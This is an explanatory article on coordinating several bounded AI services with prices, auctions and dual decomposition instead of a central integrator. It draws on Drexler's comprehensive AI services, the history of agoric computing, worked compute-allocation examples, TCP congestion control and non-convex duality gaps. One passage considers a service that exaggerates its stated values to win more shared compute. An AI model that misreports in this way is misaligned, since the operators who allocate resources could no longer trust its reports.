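# Coordinating separate AI services by prices and auctions instead of a central integrator

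## What does a central integrator do for a set of bounded AI services?

An organisation can divide a large job among several bounded AI services, each of which does a defined task within limits on time, resources and scope, and then stops. Because the parts of the job draw on the same money, machines and time, someone or something has to weigh them against each other. A central integrator is a component or person that sees enough of the whole job to do this. Developers often give the role to an orchestrator, an AI model or program that splits the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. Economists and computer scientists have long studied an alternative in which each worker faces a price for the shared resources it uses, and decides how much to use by comparing that price with what the resources would help it achieve. An auction, in which workers bid for tasks or resources, is one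 way to set such prices.

### A release on Friday

Suppose a software company plans to release a new version of its payroll program on Friday and gives the work to three services. The coding service fixes bugs and adds a feature, the testing service runs the program on many cases to find remaining bugs, and the documentation service writes the manual and the notes for customers. The company has rented 100 hours of processor time and cannot get more before Friday. A shared limit like this is called a coupling constraint. It ties the services together because an hour used by one is unavailable to the others.

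Each service can estimate what extra processor time would do for its own part of the work. The figures below are invented, but they follow a common pattern in which early hours achieve more than later ones. Each entry is the dollar value to the company of one more ten-hour block.

| Block of ten hours | Coding | Testing | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Second | 2,400 | 1,900 | 200 |
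| Third | 1,800 | 1,300 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1,200 | 900 | 0 |
| Fifth | 400 | 800 | 0 |
| Sixth | 300 | 0 | 0 |

If each service took every block that has some value in its own column, coding would use 60 hours, testing 50 and documentation 20, for a total of 130 hours when the company has 100. Deciding which service should get fewer hours requires comparing the columns. For example, a sixth block of coding is worth $300, but the same ten hours would be worth $800 in testing.

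Suppose services get hours in the order they ask, with coding first, then testing, then documentation. Coding takes 60 hours, testing takes the remaining 40, and customers get no manual. The total value is $15,700. Cutting every request by ten hours instead raises the total to $16,400. The best split uses the ten most valuable blocks in the table, which gives 40 hours to coding, 50 to testing and 10 to documentation, for a total of $16,800. Economists use the term social welfare for the total value an allocation produces minus its costs, whoever receives it. The 100 hours cost the same under all three splits, so ranking them by value also ranks them by welfare.

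A manager who has the whole table can quickly pick the blocks, but a price reaches the same split without anyone having the table. Suppose the company charges each service $60 an hour, or $600 a block, and each service takes only the blocks worth more than that to it. Coding takes four blocks, testing takes all five of its blocks, and documentation takes one, which adds up to exactly 100 hours. Any charge between $40 and $80 an hour would have the same effect. The price is only a charge per unit of the shared resource, and no money has to leave the company. It represents the value the hour could have produced elsewhere. A component that receives only total requests can find a suitable charge by trial, raising it while requests exceed 100 hours and lowering it while hours go unused.

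The deadline also makes the services compete for time. Thorough testing has to wait until the code stops changing, so each extra day of coding leaves one less day for testing. The harm from losing that day isn't visible in the coding task, because the faults that slip through turn up after the release, in customers' payslips. The table simplifies by treating the columns as independent, when an hour of testing is worth more if there is more new code to test.

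Other conflicts have little to do with the budget. Suppose the coding service renames a setting, which takes seconds. The documentation service must then correct every page that mentions the setting, and test scripts that still use the old name fail. Neither effect is visible within the coding task.

### Dividing, allocating and keeping consistent

A manager handling these conflicts divides the work, allocates shared resources, and keeps the results consistent. These three jobs look like a single activity because one manager would usually do them all.

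Dividing the work comes first. The company split the release into code, tests and documentation. It could instead have split it by subject, with one service doing the code, tests and manual pages for tax, another doing the same for holiday pay, and so on. That would produce fewer mismatches between manual and program, but more collisions in the code that tax and holiday pay both use. Whoever divides the job determines each solver's subproblem, the part it handles with its own information, and so determines which limits the solvers will have to share.

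Allocating shared resources means deciding how many processor hours, test machines or days each part gets. Keeping the results consistent means checking that the manual and the program use the same names for settings, that the tests ran on the version that ships, and that the notes to customers list the faults the coding service repaired. The integrator has to compare the contents of the parts to check this, because the amount each part consumed doesn't show whether they are consistent.

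Prices mainly help allocate shared resources. A price needs something countable that one service can have less of so that another can have more, such as processor hours, or days before a deadline once someone has divided the week into slots. Whole tasks also qualify when several services could each do the same one, which is the usual case for an auction. Prices don't help services agree on the name of a software setting. If one service uses one name in the program and another uses a different name in the manual, neither has too much or too little of anything, and payments can't determine which name is right.

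A central integrator contributes knowledge of how the parts depend on one another. The company could discourage idle renaming by charging the coding service for every page that documentation has to correct, but someone must first know that those pages depend on that name. The integrator also divides up resources and tasks, which someone must do before a company can set prices for them.

### Drexler's model of AI services

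Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what advanced AI might look like if it consisted of many bounded services instead of one general system with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls this comprehensive AI services, a pool of systems that together can perform any task open to AI, including developing new services. He wrote it between 2016 and 2018, before companies sold agents built on language models, to address a debate in which many researchers pictured advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself.

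A service in Drexler's model delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". When developers describe a task, they limit its purpose, its scope of action, the resources it may use and the side effects it may have. His standard example is machine translation. Google's translation system aims only to translate the sentence in front of it, and more knowledge of history or chemistry would improve the translation without widening the task. Subgoals such as acquiring resources or ensuring its own survival would not benefit such a system and would waste computation.

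Drexler expects developers to keep services narrow because off-task abilities use computation. If they train a system for one task and penalize the computation it uses, training tends to remove whatever does not serve the task. He adds that developers can set the size of this penalty to shape the system, regardless of the market price of computing. The penalty resembles the $60 charge in the release example, but it applies within the development of one service and does not settle anything between services.

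Boundedness is also why the services need an integrator. A coding service that pursues only its own task has no reason to leave ten hours for the tests. Drexler notes that, in game theory, rational agents that interact need not reach even an outcome in which no one could gain without someone else losing. He finds it reassuring that a set of services therefore need not behave as one agent with one aim, and he considers rivalry between services useful because one can criticise what another proposes. But the company with a release on Friday loses value if nothing coordinates these independent services.

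He answers that coordination is itself a service. High-level services employ and coordinate lower-level ones, so a system can serve its own clients while using narrower systems, and some providers specialise in combining and coordinating others. This involves, he says, consulting users about what they want, selecting and configuring services, supplying them with resources, monitoring quality, and upgrading the providers. He argues that each of these tasks is bounded in scope and duration, like any other. On this view, a central integrator can be another bounded service that coordinates the rest, rather than an open-ended agent.

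Drexler illustrates the division of labour with a 2017 translation model. A managing component sent each sentence fragment to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands, and the networks came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them specialities. But the developers trained the manager and the networks together as one model, so the example is weaker evidence about services that separate teams build and then try to combine.

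To match tasks with services, Drexler proposes representing each task and service as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions, and training these representations so that services lie near the tasks they do well. The services nearest a new task are the candidates to perform it. He cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million points within milliseconds, and that the Chinese retailer Alibaba uses to recommend products. If a task has no service nearby, a request goes to the services that build new ones. This kind of matching can establish which service should write the manual, but similarity between tasks and services doesn't determine how many of the 100 hours the manual should get.

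He discusses allocation when he turns to automating biomedical research. Managing projects and allocating resources there requires assessing competing proposals on technical merit and on their costs and benefits to people. The passage gives these criteria and leaves a manager, human or automated, to weigh them.

In Drexler's view, such a manager needs rather little of the specialists' knowledge. Developing and operating a chemical plant takes organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but managing across these fields overlaps only slightly with the knowledge inside each of them. Likewise, in the release example, whoever allocates the hours needs to read only the table of values, not the code. This supports the case for a central integrator, which can work from a summary. It supports the case for prices at least as much, because with prices each service has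 to reveal even less than its column of the table. Both approaches depend on the services having sound estimates of what an extra hour would achieve, and on their reporting or using those estimates honestly.

### Who proposed prices for the job

Proposals to use prices to weigh competing demands are older than AI services. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that good allocation depends on facts scattered among many people, and that no single mind can have them all. He held that prices let people act on what they know locally while adjusting to scarcity elsewhere.

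CommerceNet, a group that promoted electronic commerce, repeats a survey's claim that the idea in computing goes back to Ivan Sutherland, who auctioned turns on a shared computer in 1968. Two decades later, Drexler took it up with Mark Miller of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) observed that computer science was moving from centralised towards decentralised control, and called market mechanisms a natural extension of that movement. They named their approach agoric, from the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. The ULS Workshop Wiki's *AgoricComputation* page reproduces their definition of it as software "using market mechanisms", built on foundations that let its components withhold or pass on information, access and resources.

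A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), develops two such mechanisms. An auction for processor time sets priorities flexibly. Market negotiations over storage let machines reclaim memory that no program still uses, even when it is spread across systems whose owners do not trust one another.

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at a US Air Force laboratory, developed a way of programming with markets. Wellman (1992) applied his WALRAS software to a simplified problem of distributed transport planning. Wellman (1993), in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, set out the general method. The programmer describes an artificial economy of computational agents, and the software finds the prices at which supply equals demand. The trades at those prices determine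 what each agent does and which resources it gets. His test case was moving several kinds of goods through one network. Wellman claimed effective decentralisation with very little communication, but only "under certain conditions". The table for the release meets an important one of these conditions, because within each column each block of hours is worth less than the one before it.

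## How can a price lead separate solvers to one joint plan?

In the payroll example, a component that received only total requests could find a workable charge for processor time by trial and error. Dual decomposition solves a joint problem with a systematic version of this search. It charges each solver a price for the resources they share and adjusts the price until the requests fit the limits. If the problem meets certain mathematical conditions, the price provably settles and the solvers' separate choices add up to the best joint plan.

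### Two services and six units of compute

Suppose two services share 6 units of compute. Service 1 gets value 12x − x² from x units, and service 2 gets 6x − x²/2. Returns diminish for both. When service 1 already has x units, a little more compute is worth 12 − 2x per unit to it, and the same figure for service 2 is 6 − x. The joint problem is to choose amounts x₁ and x₂ that

maximise (12x₁ − x₁²) + (6x₂ − x₂²/2), subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6.

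If there were no limit, each service would use 6 units, for a total of 12. The limit is all that ties the services together, and dual decomposition replaces it with a charge. Let λ be a price per unit. The Lagrangian is the total value plus the price times whatever compute the plan leaves unused:

L = (12x₁ − x₁²) + (6x₂ − x₂²/2) + λ(6 − x₁ − x₂).

A plan may now exceed 6 units, but it loses λ for each unit of excess. Collecting the terms by service gives

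L = [12x₁ − x₁² − λx₁] + [6x₂ − x₂²/2 − λx₂] + 6λ.

Each bracket contains only one service's amount, so once someone announces a price, each service can maximise its own bracket, which is its value minus its charge. Service 1 buys until the marginal value of compute equals the price, so 12 − 2x₁ = λ and x₁ = 6 − λ/2. Service 2 buys x₂ = 6 − λ, or nothing if the price is above 6.

The dual function, g(λ), is the highest value that L can reach at a given price. Putting the two purchases back into L gives g(λ) = 54 − 6λ + ¾λ² for prices up to 6. Its slope at any price equals 6 minus the total that the services request. So g falls as the price rises whenever requests exceed supply, and the lowest point of g is the price at which requests and supply match. A price-setter can look for that point with a simple rule:

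new price = old price + step × (total requests − 6), with zero as the lowest price allowed.

In each round, the price-setter sends out one price, and each service replies with the amount it would buy at that price. The price-setter adds these amounts and compares the total with the limit. It never receives the services' value formulas, and neither service receives any information about the other. If there are several shared limits, each has its own price, and a service pays for every resource it uses.

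The table starts from a price of 0 and uses a step of 0.5.

| Price | Service 1 requests | Service 2 requests | Total requested | g at this price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 54 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 42.75 |
| 3.75 | 4.13 | 2.25 | 6.38 | 42.05 |
| 3.94 | 4.03 | 2.06 | 6.09 | 42.00 |
| 4 (limit) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 42 |

Each round removes three quarters of the remaining gap between the price and 4. At a price of 4, service 1 gets 4 units of compute, worth 32, and service 2 gets 2 units, worth 10, for a total of 42. An equal split would be worth 40.5. With 3 units each, a little more compute would be worth 6 per unit to service 1 and only 3 to service 2, so moving some from service 2 to service 1 raises the total.

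The final price of 4 is also the shadow price of compute, the rate at which the best total rises as the compute limit rises. Raising the limit from 6 units to 6.1 increases the best total by about 0.4. Raising it by a whole unit adds 3.67, slightly less than 4, because returns diminish. A company that can rent a little more compute for less than 4 per unit gains by renting it, and can work this out without knowing what either service does.

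A price can also bring solvers to agree on a number. *Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) describes a circuit in which different solvers design different parts. Two neighbouring parts must assume the same electrical load where they connect. Each solver picks a figure for the load and pays or receives a price on it, and the price changes until the two figures match. This works because a load, unlike the name of a software setting, can be too high or too low, so a price can push it up or down.

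### Why the settled price gives the best plan

At a price of 4, each service buys the amount that maximizes its value minus its charge, and together they use exactly 6 units. Under any other division of the 6 units, neither service's value minus charge can be higher, because each had already chosen its best amount. The charges total 24 under every division, so the total value can't be higher either. The physicist Hugh Everett published a general version of this argument in 1963. It makes no assumption about the shape of the value functions, but it starts from a price at which requests match supply and doesn't prove that such a price exists.

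A suitable price exists when the problem is convex, meaning that mixing two workable plans gives a workable plan at least as good as the average of the two. In the example, the best total is 32.67 with 4 units of compute and 48.67 with 8. Mixing those two plans half and half gives a plan for 6 units worth at least their average, 40.67, and the best plan for 6 units is worth 42. The same holds for any other two amounts, so a graph of the best total against the amount of compute never bends upwards. A straight line can therefore touch the graph at 6 units and stay above it everywhere else, and the slope of that line is the price.

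The lowest value of g then equals the best total that any plan can reach, a result called strong duality. The standard proof also requires a workable plan that uses less than the shared limit, such as one that uses 5 units here. When work comes in indivisible chunks, the graph can have dents that no straight line touches, and then there may be no price that produces the best plan.

At any price, even before the price settles, no workable plan can be worth more than g. To calculate g, the price-setter also needs each service to report its value minus its charge. It can then compare g with the value of any workable plan it has and stop when the two are close enough.

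The method dates from the early 1960s. *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Boyd, credits it to Everett, George Dantzig, Philip Wolfe and Jacques Benders. Dantzig and Wolfe's 1960 paper dealt with linear programs, in which values and limits grow in proportion to amounts. In their method, a central program sets prices, each part returns a plan, and the central program mixes the plans it has collected. Economists had long called this kind of price adjustment *tâtonnement*, or groping, and in the 1930s Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board run an economy this way.

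### Requests that overshoot and prices that swing

In every row of the table above except the last, the services request more than 6 units. This is normal because the method replaces the hard limit with a price, and requests can exceed the limit until the price is right. The company can have the services exchange prices and requests as messages and start work only when the price has settled, or it can repair an early plan. In a network example, Boyd and colleagues cut each user's flow in proportion to the worst overload on its route. If the price-setter does the same at a price of 3, it shrinks the requests from 4.5 and 3 to 3.6 and 2.4. That plan is worth 41.76, and g is 42.75 at this price, so one price change produced a workable plan less than 1 below the best.

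A price-setter could also start too high. From a price of 6, with the same step of 0.5, the price falls to 4.5 and then 4.13, and the services request 3 units, then 5.25, then 5.81. Their requests never exceed the limit, but some compute sits idle until the price comes down.

The step determines whether the price settles and how fast. In the example, total requests fall by 1.5 units when the price rises by 1, so each round multiplies the distance from the right price by 1 − 1.5 × step. A step of 2/3 would reach the right price, 4, in one round, but the price-setter would have to know the 1.5 in advance. With a step of 4/3, the multiplier is −1. At a starting price of 3, the services request 7.5 units, 1.5 too many, so the price rises by 2 to 5. At 5 they request 4.5 units, 1.5 too few, so the price falls back to 3. The price keeps swinging between 3 and 5, and with a larger step the swings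 grow.

When more solvers share a limit, their combined requests usually respond more strongly to the price, so the largest safe step gets smaller. If the strength of that response is unknown, the price-setter can shrink the step each round, for example by dividing the initial step by the round number. Boyd and colleagues recommend a shrinking step when requests can jump. A small constant step is enough if requests change smoothly.

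A separate problem arises when a small price change makes a service's requests jump. Suppose a third service gets exactly 4 from every unit of compute, however many it has. At a price of 3.99 it requests as much as it can use, at 4.01 it requests nothing, and at exactly 4 every amount is equally good. The price can settle while this service's requests still don't match what is available. Boyd and colleagues' guarantee that requests will settle along with prices covers only solvers whose returns strictly diminish.

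Averaging the requests over rounds helps with both swings and jumps. In the example where the price swings endlessly, the services request 4.5 and 3 units at the low price and 3.5 and 1 at the high price. The averages are 4 and 2, which is the best plan. They are exactly right because both services' requests change linearly with price. *Duality and Decomposition Techniques* (Lu, Combes and Proutiere, 2013), a lecture at the Swedish university KTH, presents a general result that the running average of the requests approaches a workable plan even when the requests in single rounds keep breaking the limits.

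Another remedy changes what the solvers maximise. Boyd says plain dual decomposition "works, with lots of assumptions; often slow". In 1969, Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell proposed a more robust method, which adds a penalty on the square of the overshoot. But the square contains the product of x₁ and x₂, so the problem no longer splits into separate parts. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which French researchers proposed in 1976, keeps the penalty but lets the problem be split again. Each solver is penalised for deviating from its own target, which is its last request minus an equal share of the last overshoot.

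ADMM ends the swing in the example. With the starting price of 3 and the price change still 4/3 of the total excess, the first step is the same as before. The services request 4.5 and 3, and the price rises to 5. But now service 1 has a target of 3.75 and service 2 has a target of 2.25, and each loses 4/3 times the square of its distance from its target. Service 1 therefore requests 3.64 instead of 3.5, and service 2 requests 1.91 instead of 1. The total is 5.55 instead of 4.5, so the price falls only to 4.40, then to 4.17 and 4.07. The price swings less because each solver is partly committed to its recent requests. According to Boyd, ADMM converges for practically any convex problem that has a price supporting the best plan. It adds little communication, since each solver needs only the average overshoot in addition to the price.

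### Handing out quantities instead

A coordinator can avoid overshoot by sending quantities and asking for prices in return, a method called primal decomposition. The coordinator allots 3 units to each service, and each replies with what a little more compute would be worth to it, 6 for service 1 and 3 for service 2. The coordinator then moves compute to the service with the higher reply, say 0.2 units for each unit of difference between the replies. Repeating this raises service 1's allotment from 3 to 3.6, then 3.84, then 3.94, and the total value from 40.5 to 41.76, 41.96 and 41.99.

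Boyd's *Decomposition Methods* points out that every intermediate plan respects the limit as long as each solver can do its task with its allotment. The company could use these plans immediately and improve them while the services work. But an allotment can be too small for a service to use, and the coordinator then has to find this out and revise it.

The two methods also gather different information. A price-setter needs only the sum of the requests, so a thousand solvers are no harder for it to handle than two. A coordinator that hands out quantities has to keep a record for each solver and learn what additional compute is worth to each one. This makes it closer to the central integrator of the payroll release, although it still never receives a whole column of the table.

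### Congestion control on the internet

Internet congestion control does a similar job. Many computers send data at once over links with limited capacity, and no machine has a list of the senders or of how much each one's data matters. Each sender runs the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which raises the sending rate while data arrives smoothly and cuts it when lost packets or delays indicate that a link on the route is full.

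Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed a family of rules that generalise this behaviour. They treated the network as a joint problem in which each sender gets value from its rate and the links' capacities are the shared limits. They found that the rates settle at the optimum of this problem and that the network's signals can be read as shadow prices. When each sender's value grows with the logarithm of its rate, the optimum is "proportionally fair", meaning that if the network moved to any other workable set of rates, the senders' percentage changes in rate would sum to zero or less. A sender with this kind of value halves its rate when the price on its route doubles.

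*Optimization Flow Control—I* (Low and Lapsley, 1999) sets out the price version as an algorithm. Each link sets a price per unit of bandwidth, raising it when traffic exceeds the link's capacity and lowering it otherwise. Each sender receives only the sum of the prices on its route and picks the rate that maximizes its value minus its charge. If a route crosses three links with prices 1, 0 and 3, the sender pays 4 per unit. The link with price 0 has spare capacity, so adding more would gain nothing.

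Low and Lapsley tested the algorithm on two connected PCs, with three senders that started 40 seconds apart. The measured rates stayed close to the calculated optimum as senders came and went, and the three senders had equal shares when all were active. When one sender's value function was then doubled, that sender got twice the bandwidth of each of the others and raised the price on its link. This was a small test under calm conditions, and Low and Lapsley claim only that the algorithm tracks the optimum when the network changes slowly.

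Messages in a real network arrive late and out of sync. Low and Lapsley offered a proof that the algorithm still converges when links and senders act on old information, provided that the gaps between updates are bounded and the step size is small enough. Karbowski (2002), in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article*, found an error that left this proof incomplete, and proposed a repair. The convergence proof for synchronised updates does not depend on this proof.

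The algorithm could not run unchanged on the internet, because it needs links to send prices and senders to report rates. The internet uses cruder signals, and Low (2003), in *A duality model of TCP and queue management algorithms*, showed how they fit the same mathematics. The sending rates are the quantities, and the measures of congestion are the prices. Standard versions of TCP, such as Reno and Vegas, adjust the quantities, while the rules routers use to manage their queues adjust the prices. The simplest of these rules drops packets when the queue is full. Low, Peterson and Wang (2000), in *Understanding TCP Vegas*, proved that the rates under Vegas settle at a weighted form of proportional fairness if the routers have enough room to queue packets.

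Engineers added congestion control to TCP in the late 1980s to keep the network from collapsing under congestion, and the interpretation in terms of prices came later. In that interpretation, the protocol's rules imply the value functions, which may be far from what people would pay for a video call or a backup. The internet is therefore good evidence that price-like signals can coordinate a very large number of senders, but weaker evidence that they direct a resource to its most valuable use.

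### Prices without a price-setter

Each internet link sets a price for its own traffic, because all of that traffic passes through it. Some groups of solvers have no such shared point, or their owners don't want one party to set the price. *Distributed Dual Subgradient Methods with Averaging and Applications to Grid Optimization* (Liu, Bose and colleagues, 2021) describes how these solvers can do without a price-setter. Each solver keeps its own copy of the price, averages it with its neighbours' copies, and then adjusts the result based on its own use of the resource.

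In the two-service example, each service takes responsibility for half the limit, 3 units. In each round, it averages the two copies of the price, then adds the step times the difference between its request and 3. With a step of 0.1, service 1's copy settles at 4.13 and service 2's at 3.94. The services request 3.94 and 2.06 units, which add up to 6 and are worth 41.99. The copies stay slightly apart because service 1 uses more than its half, which raises its copy each round, while service 2 uses less, which lowers its copy. A step of 0.5 leaves a wider gap, with copies at 4.5 and 3.75 and a total value of 41.91.

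Liu and colleagues study a better algorithm, which also averages the requests over time so that the latest plan is usable. Their error measure combines lost value with violations of the shared limits. They prove that this error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound. An earlier analysis found a slower rate without a coordinator and attributed the difference to decentralising, but the new proof removes that difference. The bound is still looser for poorly connected networks, where information spreads more slowly among neighbours.

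The researchers tested the algorithm in simulations of power grids. In one, the operators of neighbouring areas plan the flows between them without sharing all their data. In another, small generators and batteries in a local grid adjust to changing conditions. The algorithm kept up with the changes in small networks but did worse in larger ones, so the researchers advise grouping devices when speed matters. They also had to simplify the physics of the grids, because the exact equations are not convex.

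Prices can also belong to pairs of neighbours. In a scheme from the control engineer Rantzer's *Games and Price Mechanisms for Distributed Control*, a "market maker" for each pair of computers that share a variable changes the price until their versions of the variable agree. The prices also allow a check on the quality of the joint plan without anyone calculating its total cost or the lowest possible total. If each computer finds that its cost, including payments, is at most 1.1 times the lowest it could reach at the current prices, then the total cost is at most 1.1 times the lowest possible total. This follows from adding up the computers' costs, because the payments cancel when what one computer pays, another receives.

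### One unit of value and no private budgets

All these methods add up the solvers' values, which makes sense only if the solvers measure value in the same unit. Suppose service 2 uses a scale that makes its values twice as large as they would be on service 1's scale. Its stated formula becomes 12x − x², the same as service 1's. The price settles at 6, each service gets 3 units, and the true total value is 40.5 instead of 42. Nothing in the exchange of prices and requests would reveal the mistake.

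Deliberate exaggeration has the same effect. It raises the true value of service 2's work from 10 to 13.5, so service 2 is tempted to exaggerate if the price is only a number in a message. If it has to pay, its 3 units cost 18 and it loses 4.5, whereas with honest requests it gains 2. Low and Lapsley likewise observe that bandwidth prices give senders a reason to choose the jointly best rates if the senders actually pay them, and are otherwise just a control signal. Even when buyers are charged, a large one can have a reason to ask for less than it wants, to bring the price down, and auction designers have worked on rules to prevent this.

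In dual decomposition, a solver has no budget limit and can buy any amount that is worth its price. Suppose instead that service 1 has a budget of 8. At a price of 4 it would request 4 units, but it can afford only 2. The price drops until requests match supply again, at a price of 2.83, where service 1 gets 2.83 units and service 2 gets 3.17. The total value is 39.9, less than an equal split would give. The price now reflects service 1's budget as well as the value of its work.

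Prices may never settle when traders' budgets depend on them. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) constructs an economy with three traders and three goods. Trader 1 owns one unit of good 1, trader 2 one unit of good 2, and trader 3 one unit of good 3. Trader 1 wants goods 1 and 2, trader 2 wants goods 2 and 3, and trader 3 wants goods 3 and 1, each in equal amounts, as people want left and right shoes. Each trader's budget is the price of what it owns, so at prices p₁, p₂ and p₃, trader 1 can buy p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of each good it wants. The price of each good changes at a rate equal to demand minus supply.

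Supply and demand match only when the three prices are equal. Scarf proved that, under this rule, the sum of the squares of the prices and the product of the prices both stay constant. If the squares add up to 3, the balanced prices are 1, 1 and 1, and their product is 1. Prices of 1.4, 1 and 0.2 also have squares that add up to 3, but their product is 0.28. At these prices, demand falls short of supply by 0.29 for good 1 and 0.04 for good 3, and exceeds it by 0.42 for good 2, so the second price rises while the others fall. Because the product stays at 0.28, the prices never reach the balance point and circle it forever.

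This cycle comes from the traders' budgets, not from the step size, since prices in Scarf's model change continuously. A higher price for compute always reduces what the two services request, but a higher price for good 2 also makes trader 2 richer, so trader 2 keeps more of the good and offers less for sale just when it is scarce. Scarf's model also has no joint total, like the 42 in the example, that price changes could bring closer. A company that charges services for compute in its own accounts, and judges them on value minus charges, stays within the conditions of the proof. If it instead gives each service a stock of resources to trade for what it needs, it may create an economy like Scarf's.

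The shoe-like preferences are extreme, but Scarf also built examples with smoother ones in which prices move away from balance into a lasting cycle. He thought instability was probably fairly common. But prices do settle when there are only two goods, or when the goods are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one always raises demand for the others. AI services often need goods together, such as processors and memory, so those goods may not be substitutes in this sense.

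Scarf allowed that his rule for changing prices might not describe markets well. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports a laboratory test in which participants traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers, instead of responding to announced prices. Average prices in each period still cycled in the direction the model predicted, and they converged in the versions where it predicted convergence. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that the same balance point can be unstable under one rule for adjusting prices and stable under another.

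## When is there no price that produces the best plan?

Dual decomposition is guaranteed to find the best joint plan only if the problem is convex, and many planning problems are not. Some jobs are all-or-nothing. A half-finished security audit, for example, may be worth nothing. With jobs like this, there may be no price that produces the best plan, even if every service is honest and however long the price-setter searches.

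### Three jobs and ten units of compute

Three services share 10 units of compute, and each has one job. A job earns its full value if it gets all the units it needs, and nothing if it gets fewer.

| Job | Units needed | Value | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 1.50 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 1.33 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

Jobs A and B together need 12 units, so they don't fit. B and C fit and are worth 13. A and C also fit and are worth 14, so they are the best plan.

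A service that pays a price per unit runs its job if the job is worth more per unit than the price. C therefore runs only if the price is 1.25 or lower. But B also runs at any such price, because B is worth more per unit than C.

| Price per unit | Jobs worth running | Units requested |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | A, B, C | 16 |
| 1.25 to 1.33 | A, B | 12 |
| 1.33 to 1.50 | A | 6 |
| Above 1.50 | none | 0 |

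Total requests jump from 16 to 12 to 6 and are never 10. The dual function, which gives an upper limit on the value of any workable plan, is

g(λ) = 10λ + max(0, 9 − 6λ) + max(0, 8 − 6λ) + max(0, 5 − 4λ).

The bound equals 22 at a price of 0, falls to 14.5 at 1.25 and 14.33 at 1.33, and then rises to 15 at 1.50. The lowest bound is 14.33 and the best plan is worth 14, so the duality gap is 0.33. At a price of 1.33, B's charge equals its value, so its service does equally well by running B or dropping it. Only A is worth more than its charge, and A alone is worth 9.

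Running A and two thirds of B would give a total of 14.33. Running A alone one third of the time and A with B two thirds of the time gives the same total on average and uses 10 units on average. No real plan for 10 units does as well, so on a graph of the best total against the amount of compute, the point at 10 units falls below the straight line between those two plans.

Everett's argument about settled prices still holds wherever requests match supply. A price of 1.40 produces the best plan for 6 units, and a price of 1.30 produces the best plan for 12. If the company could rent two more units, prices would work again, and the total would rise from 14 to 17. The hard cap causes the difficulty, because a company that could rent any amount at a fixed charge could decide on each job separately.

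The remedies that helped with overshooting requests fail here. If the price-setter keeps adjusting the price in small steps, the price hovers around 1.33 and B requests compute in about two thirds of the rounds. Averaging the requests gives A its 6 units and B the other 4, which are too few for B to achieve anything. Cutting requests in proportion is worse, because when A and B together request 12 units, each gets 5 and neither job finishes.

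The bound still shows that no plan can beat 14 by more than 0.33. But to find the plan worth 14, some component has to detect that C fits into the four units A leaves over, which requires the size and value of each job.

### Many small jobs

Now suppose there are 100 jobs of each kind and 1,000 units of compute. The best plan runs all 100 A jobs, 66 B jobs and one C job, for a total of 1,433, and the best bound is 1,433.33. The gap is still 0.33, but it has fallen from 2.4 percent of the total to about 0.02 percent. A price-setter could also get close without knowing anything about the jobs. If it charged 1.33 and accepted B jobs until no more fit, the plan would be worth 1,428. With one job of each kind, the same rule would run only A.

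The gap stays small because a single shared limit forces at most one job to be partly done. If two jobs in a mixed plan are partly done, moving compute from the one worth less per unit to the other can't lower the total value. This can continue until one of the two jobs is complete or has no compute left. Repeating it leaves at most one partly done job, and dropping that job loses at most its value. With several shared limits, the same method leaves no more partly done jobs than there are limits.

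Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, prove a general version. They measure how far each job's value function is from convex and show that the duality gap is at most the sum of the largest of these measures, taking one job for each shared limit that can bind. The bound doesn't depend on the number of jobs. For example, if a manager divides one resource among many risky projects, the loss is at most the value of the most valuable project.

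Udell and Boyd also show that this bound can't be tightened in general. If each job needs one whole unit and the supply is slightly less than one, no job can run, but the best price gives a bound worth nearly a whole job. In a related example, many identical jobs each need one unit and the supply is slightly short of enough for all. Splitting the supply equally finishes no jobs, while concentrating it finishes all but one. These two plans look equally good if jobs are treated as divisible. Udell and Boyd's procedure avoids plans like the equal split by optimising a random objective over all the plans that look equally good, which leads to a corner of that set, where few jobs are split.

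These results rest on the Shapley–Folkman theorem, which *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) says first appeared in economist Ross Starr's 1969 study of markets with non-convexities. The theorem concerns the set of options each job has. Job A, for example, can only use 0 units for a value of 0 or 6 units for a value of 9. Adding up the choices of many such jobs gives a set of possible totals with few holes. Starr (2010) describes the sum of many non-convex sets as "approximately convex". In his version, the distance from any mixed total to the nearest achievable one is at most L√N, where L is the radius of the largest set and N is the number of quantities being added up, such as units and value. This bound does not depend on the number of sets, so adding jobs makes the totals larger without making the holes larger.

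The bound depends on the largest jobs, so one very large job can still cause a large loss. The bound also weakens as the number of shared limits grows. Forty services that share a single token budget might lose one job's worth of value. If they also share dozens of specific machines, licences and reviewers, almost every job could go wrong without exceeding the bound.

### Tasks that are worth something only together

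Compute units are interchangeable, so one price can cover them all. A company may also have to allocate distinct things, such as a particular machine on Tuesday morning or a whole task that only one service should do, and each of these needs its own price. Prices clear the market if every buyer can have the purchase it likes best at those prices and nothing with a positive price is left over.

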